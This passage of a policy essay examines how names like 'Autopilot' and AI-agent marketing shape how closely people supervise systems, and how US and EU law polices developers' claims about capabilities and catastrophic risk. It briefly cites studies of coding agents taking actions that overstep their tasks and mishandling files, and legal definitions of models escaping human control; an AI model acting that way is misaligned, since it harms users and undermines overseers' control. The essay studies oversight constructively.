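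The clearest example concerns AI's benefits. At the first hearing, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said AI tools might one day help address climate change and cure cancer, but added that "our current systems aren't yet capable of doing these things". At the second, the subcommittee's chair, Richard Blumenthal, listed "curing cancer" among AI's "enormously productive uses", without the qualification. If Blumenthal was repeating Altman's claim, he turned a careful statement about the future into an overstatement about the present.

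The evidence that senators got these ideas from industry is weaker. To show that senators shared industry's belief that AI is inevitable, Leach quotes a scientist from the chipmaker Nvidia, who said the AI genie was "already out of the bottle", and Senator Cory Booker, who used the same image. But Booker spoke at the first hearing and the scientist at the third, so Booker didn't get the phrase from the scientist's testimony. He may have picked it up from industry elsewhere, or both may have been using a common cliché.

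Some of the quotations also allow other readings. Leach treats Blumenthal's doubt that AI development would pause as a sign that he thought AI was inevitable. But in the same statement, Blumenthal compared AI to a gold rush with "no rules" and too few law enforcers, which sounds more like an argument for regulation.

Leach worked alone, chose representative quotations and did not count how often each idea came up. The analysis shows that industry witnesses and senators talked about AI in similar ways. It does not show what the senators would have believed without the testimony, or connect the testimony to any bill or vote.

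The experiments are similarly limited, because most measured opinions after a single exposure. Hoes and Gilardi asked about support for AI policies in one of their experiments, but their article's main results concern perceptions of risk. Even a clear change in support for a policy might not change what legislators do, since they also respond to donors, party leaders and events.

The effect of a company's claims on the law is easier to trace when legislators are reacting against those claims. For example, Tesla's bold product names helped lead California to pass a stricter law on how carmakers describe driver assistance.

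## Do names and claims change how closely people supervise a system?

Critics of names such as "Autopilot" assume that the name leads users to expect a very capable system, that this expectation makes them trust it, and that trust makes them check it less often and miss errors they would otherwise have caught. Each step is plausible, but researchers have tested the effect of names on expectations far more often than the later steps, and few have tested the whole sequence in one experiment.

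A name can have a large effect on what users believe about a system but a small effect on how many errors they miss. As an invented example, suppose a bold name doubles the share of users who overestimate a system, from 20% to 40%. Half of the users who overestimate it rarely check its work, compared with 30% of other users. Users who rarely check miss 80% of errors, and the rest miss 50%. The share of users who rarely check then rises from 34% to 38%, and the share of errors missed rises from 60.2% to 61.4%. With millions of users, even one percentage point could matter, but a survey of beliefs cannot measure how many errors a name causes people to miss.

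### What drivers infer from a name

In the best-known survey on this subject, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) asked a nationally representative sample of 2,005 American drivers about five names for Level 2 systems: Autopilot, Traffic Jam Assist, Super Cruise, Driving Assistant Plus and ProPilot Assist (Teoh, 2020, *What's in a name?*). IIHS told them nothing about the systems, not even who made them. Each driver answered questions about two names chosen at random, so about 800 people judged each name.

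In IIHS's *New studies highlight driver confusion about automated systems* (2019), 48% of the people asked about Autopilot thought it would be safe to take their hands off the wheel while using it. For each of the other four system names, the figure was 33% or lower. Six percent thought a nap would be safe with Autopilot, compared with 3% for the other systems. The share of people who thought a behaviour was safe was highest for Autopilot on every behaviour in the survey, and varied less among the other four names.

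With about 800 answers per name, a gap of 15 percentage points is very unlikely to be due to chance. But many respondents had probably heard of Tesla's Autopilot in the news, so their answers may reflect the company's reputation as well as the name. According to Consumer Watchdog, Tesla objected that the survey did not represent Tesla owners or people with experience of Autopilot. This does limit what the survey shows about regular users, but the survey still describes what people expect before they have used the system.

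*What's In A Name?* (2018), a survey by the American motoring organisation AAA, found that 40% of Americans expected systems with names like Autopilot, ProPILOT or Pilot Assist to drive the car by themselves. Because AAA grouped these names together, the figure doesn't show whether a plainer name would have misled fewer people.

Plainer names can help drivers understand their role, at least when combined with reminders. Czupi and Shi (2025), in *Supporting Users' Understanding of Driving Automation Systems*, showed 37 employees of a German transport research institute videos of dashboard displays for seven driving systems. One group saw descriptive names, such as "Assisted Mode", and reminders, such as "Please supervise and correct". The other group saw names like "Premium Cruise" and "Ultimate Pilot" without reminders. The first group answered 73% of questions about the driver's role correctly,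 compared with 50% in the second. But more than half of the first group said they relied on the reminders, so the names alone may have contributed little. The groups did not differ significantly in how well they knew which activities, such as napping or watching a film, each system allowed.

Liza Dixon, a researcher on trust in automation, proposed the term "autonowashing" for exaggeration of this kind. Dixon's definition, quoted in Gizmodo, compares the way marketing and the media present vehicle automation to its technical abilities and the human supervision it needs. The mention of supervision matters because a carmaker could describe a car's abilities accurately and still mislead drivers about how closely they must watch it. In *Autonowashing* (2020), Dixon argues that such descriptions affect what users think a system can do and, later, how they interact with it. The surveys support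 the claim about what users think, but not the claim about how they interact with the system.

### How drivers behaved

In *Impact of Information on Consumer Understanding of a Partially Automated Driving System*, Singer and Jenness (2020) tested two descriptions of the same car. They covered the logos on a Cadillac equipped with Super Cruise and trained 90 drivers to use the system under one of two made-up names. Training on "AutonoDrive" emphasised what the system could do, while training on "DriveAssist" emphasised its limits and the driver's responsibility. Both groups received the same basic safety information, then drove about 31 miles on a Maryland highway with a researcher beside them.

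All but two of the 90 drivers understood from the training that they had to pay attention to the road at all times. But the AutonoDrive group was more confident that the system would avoid a crash in each of the eight dangerous situations the researchers described, even though it probably could not have handled most of them alone. This group was also more willing to eat or hold a phone conversation while driving. People can evidently know that they must supervise a system and still overestimate what it can do.

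| Measure | DriveAssist | AutonoDrive |
|---|---|---|
| Knew after the drive that the system does not respond to cars alongside | 84% | 44% |
| Time with hands away from the wheel, first stretch | 61% | 81% |
| Time with hands away from the wheel, all stretches measured | 77% | 88% |
| Time with feet away from the pedals, all stretches measured | 54% | 70% |
| Took more than five seconds to retake the wheel | 6% | 23% |

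The differences in hand and foot position show that the description affected behaviour as well as opinions. But Super Cruise allows drivers to take their hands off the wheel, so doing this showed confidence rather than misuse. Whether drivers watched the road matters more, and Singer and Jenness did not compare where the two groups looked. The car's camera also warned anyone who looked away for several seconds, which probably reduced any difference between the groups in where they looked.

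Near the end of the mapped road, the system handed control back without advance notice. The researchers had decided beforehand that a response over four seconds was too slow, and by that standard the two groups did not differ significantly. AutonoDrive drivers may have been slower, given the gap between the groups at five seconds, but few people took that long, and the researcher sometimes told drivers to take the wheel.

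The experiment also cannot isolate the effect of the name, because the training materials differed in wording and emphasis. After the drive, 42% of the AutonoDrive group said the name made the system sound more capable than it was, compared with 11% of the DriveAssist group. The AutonoDrive group as a whole still overestimated the system, so recognising an exaggeration may not protect people from it. However, the 42% who noticed the exaggeration were not necessarily the ones who overestimated the system.

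Singer and Jenness describe a German simulator experiment in which Körber, Baseler and Bengler gave drivers introductory material that either raised or lowered their trust in a Level 3 system. Drivers who received the trust-raising material spent more time looking away and were less likely to intervene when the system's driving seemed unsafe. In an emergency they took over more slowly and were more likely to crash. This is good evidence that a description can contribute to an accident. But drivers are allowed to look away at Level 3, so the effect may be different at Level 2. The researchers also designed the material to change trust, and a product name alone might change it only slightly.

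### Attention over weeks of driving

Drivers may behave differently once they are used to a car. In Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues (2025), *Behavior change associated with using partial automation among three samples of drivers*, 29 people drove for four weeks with Volvo's Pilot Assist, which steers and controls speed. The researchers estimated how likely drivers were to have both hands off the wheel, or to be distracted by something they were looking at and handling. In two of the three groups, both behaviors were more likely in the second two weeks of using Pilot Assist than in the first two. The third group did both often from the start.

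The word "Assist" in the name did not stop drivers from paying less attention. It may still have helped, since Reagan and colleagues could not rule this out without comparing the system with an identical one under a bolder name. "Pilot Assist" also may not be a very modest name, since it was one of those in AAA's survey that led people to expect a car to drive itself.

*(Mis-)use of standard Autopilot and Full Self-Driving (FSD) Beta* reports a similar change among users of a system with a much bolder name, based on interviews with 103 people in Tesla's test programme. Drivers became complacent over time with Autopilot engaged, and the interviews revealed cases of people falling asleep or attaching weights to the steering wheel, which can fool the sensor that checks for hands. Because these drivers also had long experience with the system, the interviews cannot separate the effect of the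 name from the effect of experience.

### Descriptions of software

Experiments with fake AI systems show that people's expectations of software can also depend on its description. In *The Placebo Effect of Artificial Intelligence in Human-Computer Interaction* (2022), people solved word puzzles with the help of a system that supposedly adapted to them but did nothing. The description they read changed how much they expected the system to help, and afterwards they still believed it had improved their performance. The description had no measurable effect on how many errors they made.

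A negative description may not make people expect less of a system. *AI enhances our performance, I have no doubt* (2023) gave 66 people either a positive or a negative description of a sham AI system, and they expected to perform better with it in both cases. A company that plays down its software may not make users more cautious if they already assume AI helps. Neither experiment shows how closely people would check a real system, because a sham one produces no work to check.

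### People who supervise coding agents

Researchers can measure checking more directly with coding agents, which write software and run commands on a user's computer, because researchers can plant an error and see whether the user finds it. None of the studies below varied an agent's name or its advertised abilities, so they show how well people supervise agents but not whether a different description would change that.

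In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people each completed six short programming tasks with an agent. The agent's code was correct on two tasks. On two others it contained a defect that an automatic check caught, and on the remaining two it contained a "silent" defect that the check missed. At the start, the researchers told participants that the checks covered only basic functions and did not guarantee correct code.

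Despite this warning, participants fixed the silent defect in only 28 of 71 cases, or 39%. In 79% of the cases where they failed to fix it, they rated their certainty that the code met the requirements at four or five out of five. The experiment had no group without the warning, so the warning may have helped somewhat, but it did not make most participants check well enough.

A visible failure made people more careful for a short time. They caught 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. The second figure comes from six people, so it is only a rough estimate. Overall, participants caught about the same share of silent defects before seeing a visible failure as after it.

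People also approve actions they should refuse, and the way a system asks for supervision can make a large difference to how often they do. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), participants who were asked for permission at each step approved 40% of the actions that overstepped the agent's task (96 of 238). Among the first 94 participants in the analysis, those who had written rules for the agent in advance blocked 25 percentage points more of these actions than those who decided only as each request came up.

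Users of Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, approve 97% of its requests for permission, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). This figure alone does not show that users are careless, because a perfect reviewer would approve 99% of requests if one in 100 were dangerous.

In a test, Anthropic paid 1,053 people to work on coding tasks and replaced one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 of them (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session but about 5% after 50 or more requests. Some of this drop may have come from differences between people, because those who saw many requests may have approved them faster from the start.

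This test may make human supervision look worse than it usually is. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had little to lose. Anthropic also used the results to promote an automatic check that replaces most requests for permission, which gave it an interest in showing that people perform badly. In the previous experiment, participants refused about 60% of the overreaching actions. The two results are so far apart that neither is a reliable estimate of how often people refuse dangerous actions in general.

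Developers who carefully read an agent's code don't always review its actions as closely. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 users of coding agents and found that 64% often approved at least one of seven kinds of action without close review. For individual kinds of action, the share ranged from 21% for reading passwords and other sensitive files to 36% for using the internet or outside tools. Developers who carefully read most or all of the agent's code were almost as likely to do this as other developers (61% against 67%, a difference that could be chance). Reading the code doesn't replace reviewing the actions, because an agent can delete data or expose a password without leaving a trace in the finished program.

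Of the developers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved some actions without close review, compared with 43% of those who did not know of one. Heavy users may hear about more problems and also approve more actions, but a difference remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. The survey relies on self-reports and doesn't show that awareness makes people careless, but it suggests that warning people about agents may not be enough to make them check more often.

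People may also skip checks on a system that they do not trust. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105. In 80 of these, the user had approved actions automatically, for example by turning on a setting known as "YOLO mode", after "you only live once". Some users choose such settings even though the names make the risk clear, because they would otherwise have to answer hundreds of requests in a session. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode called "bypass permissions".

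Other users do look at the request but cannot tell what they are approving, because it contains too little information. This was the case in 31 of the 290 reports. A user might see a routine-looking command to run a script, but not what the script would do to their files. A more accurate product name would not help this user, who needs to see what the command would do.

### When a modest label undersells a system

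A modest label could make users check more carefully, discourage them from using a helpful system, or have no lasting effect. Singer and Jenness describe an experiment by Beggiato and Krems in which 51 people each read one of three descriptions of adaptive cruise control, which adjusts a car's speed to the traffic ahead. One description was accurate, one left out possible problems, and one added problems that did not exist. Participants then drove in a simulator three times over six weeks.

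The people who had read about invented problems trusted the system less at first, but their trust generally grew as they used it. Those who had not been told about real problems lost trust and ended up trusting the system least. All three groups' beliefs about the system became more accurate. In this experiment, the effects of an understatement wore off with use, while an exaggeration eventually made people trust the system less than an accurate description would have. That may not happen with a product whose faults users rarely encounter.

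In Singer and Jenness's experiment, the modest name did not discourage people from using the system. Both groups used it for 92% to 93% of the drive. However, the researchers had asked them to use it as much as they felt comfortable, while a car owner who expects little of a system might never turn it on.

A modest word does not always lower trust either, as Chen and colleagues found when they presented language models as tools.

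### Does experience matter more than the name?

People may stop watching any system that works well for a long time, whatever companies call it. A simple calculation shows how experience could outweigh a first impression.

Suppose a cautious user initially expects a system to fail on 10% of tasks, as if they had already seen one failure in 10. Another user, impressed by a bolder name, expects it to fail on 2%, as if they had seen one failure in 50. Both then see it complete 200 tasks without a failure. The first user has now in effect seen one failure in 210 tasks and the second has seen one in 250, so they expect failure rates of

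1 ÷ 210 ≈ 0.48% and 1 ÷ 250 = 0.40%.

The first user's estimate was five times the second's, but now they are almost the same. Both could also be wrong, because if the system fails on 1% of tasks, about 13% of users would see no failures in 200 tasks.

Real people don't update their beliefs this neatly, but the calculation gives a testable prediction that names should matter most at first and less with use. The results from Singer and Jenness fit it fairly well. The two groups' time with hands off the wheel differed by 20 percentage points in the first stretch but by 11 over all the stretches measured. Their confidence differed significantly in all eight collision situations before the drive, but in only three afterwards.

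The gap narrowed because the DriveAssist group became more confident, not because the AutonoDrive group became more realistic. Before the drive, 27% of the DriveAssist group wrongly believed the system would slow down for a tight curve if its set speed was too high. After a smooth drive of about half an hour, 62% believed this, so the drive had undone some of the benefit of the cautious training. In another study that Singer and Jenness cite, 15 people drove the same route ten times with adaptive cruise control. Their trust settled after the fifth drive, and they tended to forget limits they had read about but never encountered.

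Reviewers of AI-written code also become more lenient with experience. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed changes that coding agents had proposed to public software projects. The reviewers approved 27.9% of these changes in the first tenth of their reviews and 42.4% in the last tenth, and wrote 22% fewer comments per review. Approval of human-written changes fell over roughly the same period, so reviewers had not become more lenient about everything.

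This looks like growing inattention, but the agents may also have improved. Yu and colleagues did not measure the quality of the code over time, and developers updated all four main agents in the study during 2025. If the code was getting better, reviewers were right to approve more of it and had less to comment on.

Experienced users may also supervise differently rather than less. Resilient Cyber's *the human in the loop illusion* cites Anthropic data showing that new users of Claude Code let it approve all its own actions in about 20% of sessions, while people with 750 sessions do so in more than 40%. But experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, according to Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic's Claude Code*. They may have learned to let it work and step in when something looks wrong. This can work for visible, reversible mistakes, but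 not for a command that deletes files immediately.

Knowledge of the work may help supervisors more than experience with agents does. In the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, people who often used agents were no better at catching silent defects than people who seldom did. But beginners in the programming language caught 17% of the defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced ones 57%, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers.

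Researchers have not settled how much of this inattention comes from names and how much from experience. They could find out by giving the same system two different names and following its users for months. Existing evidence suggests that experience does not erase every effect of a name. After driving the car, most of the AutonoDrive group still wrongly believed that it would respond to vehicles alongside, while most of the DriveAssist group knew that it would not. Little had happened during the drives to show either group how the car would behave in that situation.

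## What makes developers describe their systems accurately?

Presto corrected its filings only after learning that the SEC was investigating, and Tesla dropped "Autopilot" from its marketing after California threatened to suspend its sales licence. In both cases, someone outside the company could check the description and punish a false one. US law gives outsiders this power more often when a company exaggerates what its product can do than when it understates the dangers. California and New York have passed laws that partly correct this imbalance for frontier developers, and two of the largest developers have also agreed to give outside evaluators access.

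### How the law treats exaggeration and understatement

The FTC can act against a claim that is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something likely to affect their decisions, and it doesn't have to prove intent. A company must also have a reasonable basis for an objective claim before making it, though not for puffery such as "the smartest assistant ever". How much evidence it needs depends on factors including the type of claim, the harm if it is false and the cost of testing it. A developer that says its software matches a human lawyer needs evidence comparing the two, which DoNotPay lacked.

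In principle, these standards also cover understatement. But customers rarely complain that software does more than the seller promised, so the FTC has little reason to pursue a company for calling an autonomous product an "assistant". State attorneys general may even encourage such labels. PYMNTS's *State AGs Expand AI Enforcement Using Traditional Consumer Protection Laws* (2026) cites a law firm's analysis that these officials generally accept AI as a tool for licensed professionals but scrutinise products sold as replacements for lawyers or doctors.

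Playing down a product's dangers is riskier for a company, because safety matters to buyers. Curi (2026) reports in *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* that a group of attorneys general sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026, alleging that it misled users, including children, about its chatbot's safety. Public authorities may have to bring more of these cases if the Ninth Circuit's ruling on Tesla stands and makes it harder for buyers to sue together.

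Securities law forbids untrue statements of material facts, meaning those a reasonable investor would consider important. Investors who sue for fraud generally have to show that the company knew a statement was false or was reckless about whether it was true. The SEC can bring some charges for negligence alone, as it did against Presto. The law covers understated risks as well as exaggerated products. It can also cover understated abilities, since shareholders who sold cheaply before learning of a breakthrough would have lost money. But executives who want a high share price seldom have a reason to hide a breakthrough.

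Vague wording is often safer for a company than precise wording. *New State AI Laws Create Dual Misrepresentation Risk* (Pao, Brien and Quinn, 2026), written by partners at the law firm Cooley, gives an example. Investors sued General Motors and its driverless-taxi company, Cruise, whose executives had called the cars both "fully driverless" and "Level 4". In March 2025 a federal court in Michigan held that the investors could not sue over "fully driverless", because a reasonable investor would take it to mean only that no safety driver sat in the car. But they could sue over "Level 4", because SAE's definition of the term gave the court a standard to compare the cars with. The ruling let the case continue but did not decide whether Cruise had lied.

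Congress gave forecasts legal protection in 1995. Investors generally cannot win a private lawsuit over a listed company's forecast if the company labelled it as a forecast and gave meaningful warnings about what could go wrong. They also lose if they cannot prove the speaker knew the forecast was false. The protection could cover "our AI will run most of our customers' call centres by 2028" but not "our AI runs most of them today".

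This protection excludes initial public offerings, so Anthropic and OpenAI cannot rely on it for statements connected with their first share sales. Courts have a similar doctrine that may help them. The protection also does not bind the SEC. In June 2024 the agency's staff said they would consider whether companies had a reasonable basis for claims about AI's prospects, according to EconoTimes' *SEC Enforcement Chief Says AI Disclosures Could Trigger Action* (2026). The statement created no new obligations.

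### What companies may leave out

The law does less to deter silence than to deter misleading statements. In *Macquarie v. Moab Partners* (2024), the US Supreme Court held that investors can sue over a half-truth under the SEC's main anti-fraud rule, but not over a pure omission. The court compared a pure omission to a child not telling his parents that he ate a whole cake, and a half-truth to the child telling them that he had dessert.

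Under this rule, a developer has probably not misled its investors if it publishes nothing about biological weapons, but it may have told them a half-truth if it publishes five reassuring test results and leaves out an alarming sixth. Some documents, including the filing for a share sale, must contain certain facts even if the company has never mentioned the subject. The FTC can also treat an omission as deceptive, but mainly when the omission makes the seller's other statements or the circumstances of the sale misleading.

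These limits matter because people are bad at noticing what a company has left out, as Jin, Luca and Martin found in an experiment. The newer laws deal with this by requiring frontier developers to publish certain information.

### California's ban on false statements

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. It covers developers of general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's threshold, but most of its duties apply to those with annual revenue above $500 million. AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) requires these large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk. With each new model, they must also publish a report, which can be a system card, summarising their risk assessments and how much outside evaluators were involved.

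The law defines a frontier model by the computing power used to train it, so a developer cannot avoid publishing this report by saying that its model is not a frontier model. OpenAI gave that reason when it released GPT-4.1 without a system card in 2025. A model trained with less computing power than the law's threshold would still be exempt.

The law also forbids any "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk, which it defines as a foreseeable risk that a model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping human control. The ban applies to statements that exaggerate this risk as well as those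 that downplay it, but not to ordinary product claims, such as an inflated mathematics score.

A statement is exempt if the developer made it in good faith and it was reasonable under the circumstances. The exemption would not protect a developer that said its model could not help anyone make a biological weapon when, in the developer's own tests, the model had guided people through most of the steps. If the model had failed every test but the tests later proved inadequate, the developer could say that it honestly believed the results, and a court would have to decide whether relying on them was reasonable. The exemption protects honest mistakes, but it may also protect developers that do not test thoroughly.

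The ban on false statements about catastrophic risk applies to both large and smaller developers, but the attorney general can seek penalties only from large ones, up to $1 million per violation. If a developer had a 10% chance of being caught, the maximum penalty would deter only false statements worth less than $100,000 to it. Late amendments cut the maximum from $10 million, added the good-faith exception and made assessments of internal models confidential, according to an analysis for the California State Assembly.

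The advocacy group ARI objects in *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) that the law has no mechanism for verifying that companies keep their commitments. The law does bar developers from retaliating against employees responsible for critical safety risks if they have reasonable cause to report a violation to the attorney general. Those employees would be the most likely to know if a public statement contradicted an internal test. But the late amendments removed protection for contractors.

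### New York and the European Union

New York's RAISE Act will impose similar rules from 1 January 2027. According to the National Law Review, its original version barred developers from knowingly making false or materially misleading "statements or omissions" in documents produced under the law. The amended text, New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), extends the ban to any statement about catastrophic risk and no longer requires proof that the developer knew the statement was false, but it drops the word "omissions" and adds California's good-faith exception.

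The amendment also cut the maximum penalties by 90%, leaving them at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, as Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* explains. New York's law may be stronger than California's in other ways. DWT's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) points out that New York's financial regulator can write further rules, while California's agency has no such broad power.

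The EU relies more on reports to officials, who see much more than the public does. The AI Act requires providers of models with systemic risk to report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office without undue delay. A voluntary code of practice, which Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have signed, sets deadlines of between two and 15 days, depending on the harm. Signatories also send the AI Office a report on each such model. The Commission can fine a provider that answers a request for information with "incorrect, incomplete or misleading" material, so providers can be punished for omissions as well as errors.

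| | California | New York | EU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status in December 2026 | In force | Starts January 2027 | In force, with enforcement since August 2026 |
| False statements | Ban on those about catastrophic risk | Ban on those about catastrophic risk | Fines for misleading answers to the Commission |
| Deadline for reporting serious incidents | 15 days | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days under the code |
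| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | €15 million or 3% of turnover, whichever is higher |

In both states, developers have only 24 hours to alert the authorities if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

Federal action had not displaced either state's law by early December 2026. President Trump has ordered agencies to challenge state AI laws that stand in the way of a "minimally burdensome national standard", and DWT considers both states' laws prime targets. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, but Congress could override one, and SB 53 expressly gives way to any federal law that overrides it.

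Members of Congress have drafted bills that would override state AI laws. A bipartisan House draft would do this for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). In September, Stan (2026) described a Senate draft in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that would override state AI laws but also give AI companies a duty of care and let the government block unsafe models. Late that month, News From The States' *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (2026) reported that Congress was unlikely to act on AI's most serious risks before the November elections. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Smith (2026) expects the patchwork of state laws to survive the elections but thinks a federal standard is possible.

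### Comparing required reports with sales claims

Pao and colleagues argue that the new state laws also make older laws easier to enforce. A developer must now produce reports that investors, customers and regulators can compare with its other statements. If a report conflicts with a sales claim, the developer may have broken the AI law by filing a false report, or securities or consumer law by making a false claim.

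The investor lawsuit against Cruise shows how required reports can be used to check a company's public statements. In October 2023 one of Cruise's cars struck a pedestrian and dragged her about 20 feet. Cruise publicly suggested that the car had stopped on impact, without mentioning the dragging, but state and federal rules required it to report what had happened. The full account reached the public only after California's DMV suspended the company's permit. The court compared Cruise's public statements with the regulatory record and found the gaps large enough for investors to argue that the statements were false and that Cruise knew this or was reckless.

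Suppose an AI developer tells investors that its agent "runs a company's accounts without supervision". SB 53 requires the developer to publish a report that includes the model's intended uses, and the developer lists "drafting entries for an accountant to review". A shareholder who later loses money can cite both statements. The developer could hardly claim that it did not know the agent needed supervision, because it wrote this in its own report. It might have an innocent explanation, such as the report covering an older model, but it would have to show that investors had known the difference.

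Published reports also make it more likely that someone will notice when two statements conflict. In the earlier example of a developer with two audiences, which assumed a penalty for contradictory statements, a weak developer gained by lying to investors when the chance of exposure was below 40%. Required reports could raise the chance above that level.

This works less well for confidential reports. Both states require large developers to send officials regular summaries of the catastrophic risks from using models internally, but exempt the summaries from public-records requests. A developer could therefore describe an unreleased model one way to officials and another way to investors, and outsiders might learn of the difference only through a lawsuit or a whistleblower.

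A new Connecticut law requires large frontier developers to give their officers and directors a quarterly summary of internal reports of catastrophic risk. These summaries may provide evidence of what executives knew. If a company reassured investors shortly after its directors read an alarming summary, its lawyers would have trouble arguing that the reassurance was an honest mistake.

### The federal inquiries of autumn 2026

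On 30 September 2026 the FTC confirmed that it was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies over potential risks to consumers (CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks*). It had opened the investigation that summer. *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic, and METR* (Capelouto and Gold, 2026) reports that the inquiry also covers the evaluator METR.

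In mid-October the FTC sent Anthropic and OpenAI document demands of more than 50 pages each. A spokesperson said the agency was looking into "potential consumer protection violations", according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. Curi reports that the demands cover security incidents, safeguards, privacy policies and marketing materials. The FTC could use these documents to compare what the companies told customers about safety with their own records. OpenAI said it would "engage constructively" (Stanciuc, 2026, *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic over rogue AI safety incidents*).

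Curi (2026) reports in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* that on 26 October the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives and from people at other AI companies. Anthropic was pitching its share sale to investors the same day. It had already warned in its filing that it would probably remain subject to disproportionate government scrutiny.

The SEC is also examining AI companies' disclosures. In an interview published on 30 October, its enforcement director, David Woodcock, said investors needed accurate information so that they "know what they're getting into" (Prentice, 2026, *US SEC's top cop says agency is monitoring AI corporate disclosures*). The interview appeared amid worries about an AI bubble and did not identify any company or filing under examination. Law360's *The SEC Is Reading Your Corporate AI Disclosures* adds that the agency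 is looking for companies that fail to disclose their use of AI properly.

Neither inquiry has found that a company misled anyone, and a demand for documents does not show that one did. But an investigation can make executives check their claims more carefully if they expect the agency to act on what it finds. WilmerHale's *Numbers Tell a Story, Just Not This One* (2026) reports that the SEC's enforcement actions fell to 348 in the year to September 2026, although its leaders say they do not judge success by the number of cases and want staff to do more.

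Investigations encourage accuracy only if companies believe accuracy protects them. The FTC's chair co-chairs President Trump's AI task force, and the administration has a bad relationship with Anthropic. These facts do not show that the FTC chose its targets for political reasons. But if developers believe it did, they may put more effort into pleasing the government than into correcting their claims.

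### What outside evaluators may see and publish

An outside evaluator with access to a company can find problems that do not appear in any published document. The value of its work depends on who chooses what it examines, who can remove material from its report and who decides whether to publish.

In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that it had given six METR staff access similar to an employee's. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish. In *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026), OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, each working within an agreed scope.

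| Check | Scope | Redactions | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's own report under SB 53 | Developer, within the law's requirements | Developer, with reasons where possible | Developer must publish |
| METR at Anthropic | Access similar to an employee's | Anthropic, if narrow | METR, without an Anthropic veto |
| OpenAI's four assessors | Agreed with OpenAI | OpenAI, for confidential information | Assessors, but OpenAI can request delays |
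| US government's hacking benchmark | National security agencies | Government | Government, with the benchmark classified |

Evaluators with broad access can investigate a worrying result, but those limited to an agreed scope may never see the system that caused it. An evaluator that works on only one subject should therefore state what it did not examine, or readers may take its report as approval of the whole company.

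The power to redact can matter a great deal even if a company cannot veto the report. When Anthropic redacted parts of METR's November assessment, METR could still consider the hidden evidence in reaching its conclusions, but other researchers could not check its reasoning. SB 53 is stricter about redactions in a developer's own reports. The developer must describe and justify them as far as it safely can and keep the original text for five years, so an investigator could later check whether the hidden text was dangerous or only embarrassing.

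Anthropic compared METR's staff to the examiners who work inside banks. Bank examiners have legal powers, so a bank can't send them away after a bad report, whereas METR's access depends on an agreement with Anthropic. But METR can publish its findings, while bank examiners' reports are usually confidential.

METR works with both companies, which helps it compare them, but also means that its mistakes or loss of access could affect what the public knows about both. The FTC's inquiry could also lead evaluators to write less down if they expect their work to draw them into investigations of the companies they examine.

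Governments can test models without relying on evaluators that the developers chose. Britain's AISI designs its own tests and has published results for Anthropic's and OpenAI's models, although it still needs the developers to give it access. The US government's classified benchmark could help officials, but not customers or investors, check developers' claims about hacking.

### Standard names for product features

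Standard names would let buyers compare products without interpreting each company's advertising. In 2019 the motoring organisation AAA counted 20 names for adaptive cruise control. AAA, Consumer Reports and other groups later agreed on common terms, including "active driving assistance" for systems that steer and control speed together. Carmakers can use these terms alongside their own brand names, but they do not have to.

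AI software has no widely accepted equivalent of the levels used for self-driving cars. A useful standard would classify software by whether a person must approve its work, with labels such as "drafts for approval", "acts after approval" and "acts without approval". Customers would learn more from these labels than from "assistant" or "agent". The labels would also give courts a definition to compare a product with, as "Level 4" did in the lawsuit against Cruise.

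Companies that want to keep their claims vague would have little reason to adopt such labels voluntarily. The SAE levels depend on what the manufacturer intends, a weakness that a mandatory standard would have to avoid. If a label depended instead on whether the software can act before a person approves, a regulator could check it by using the product. Even an accurate label would probably only modestly affect how closely people supervise a system they are used to.

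### Could stricter rules make developers say less?

In the comments on *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does*, one reader objected that a ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk gives companies a reason not to discuss it. Another user, tlevin, replied that the law probably also requires companies to publish fairly detailed information on the subject, so penalising false statements made in bad faith does more good than harm. The first reader responded that nothing requires a company to discuss catastrophic risk on podcasts or in blog posts.

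Reporting requirements keep developers from staying completely silent, but executives and researchers often reveal more in interviews than in formal documents, and a cautious lawyer could ask them to stop. SB 53 seems unlikely to silence them, since it exempts reasonable statements made in good faith and its largest penalty is small for a company with more than $500 million in revenue. Shareholder lawsuits are a bigger threat because they can cost much more.

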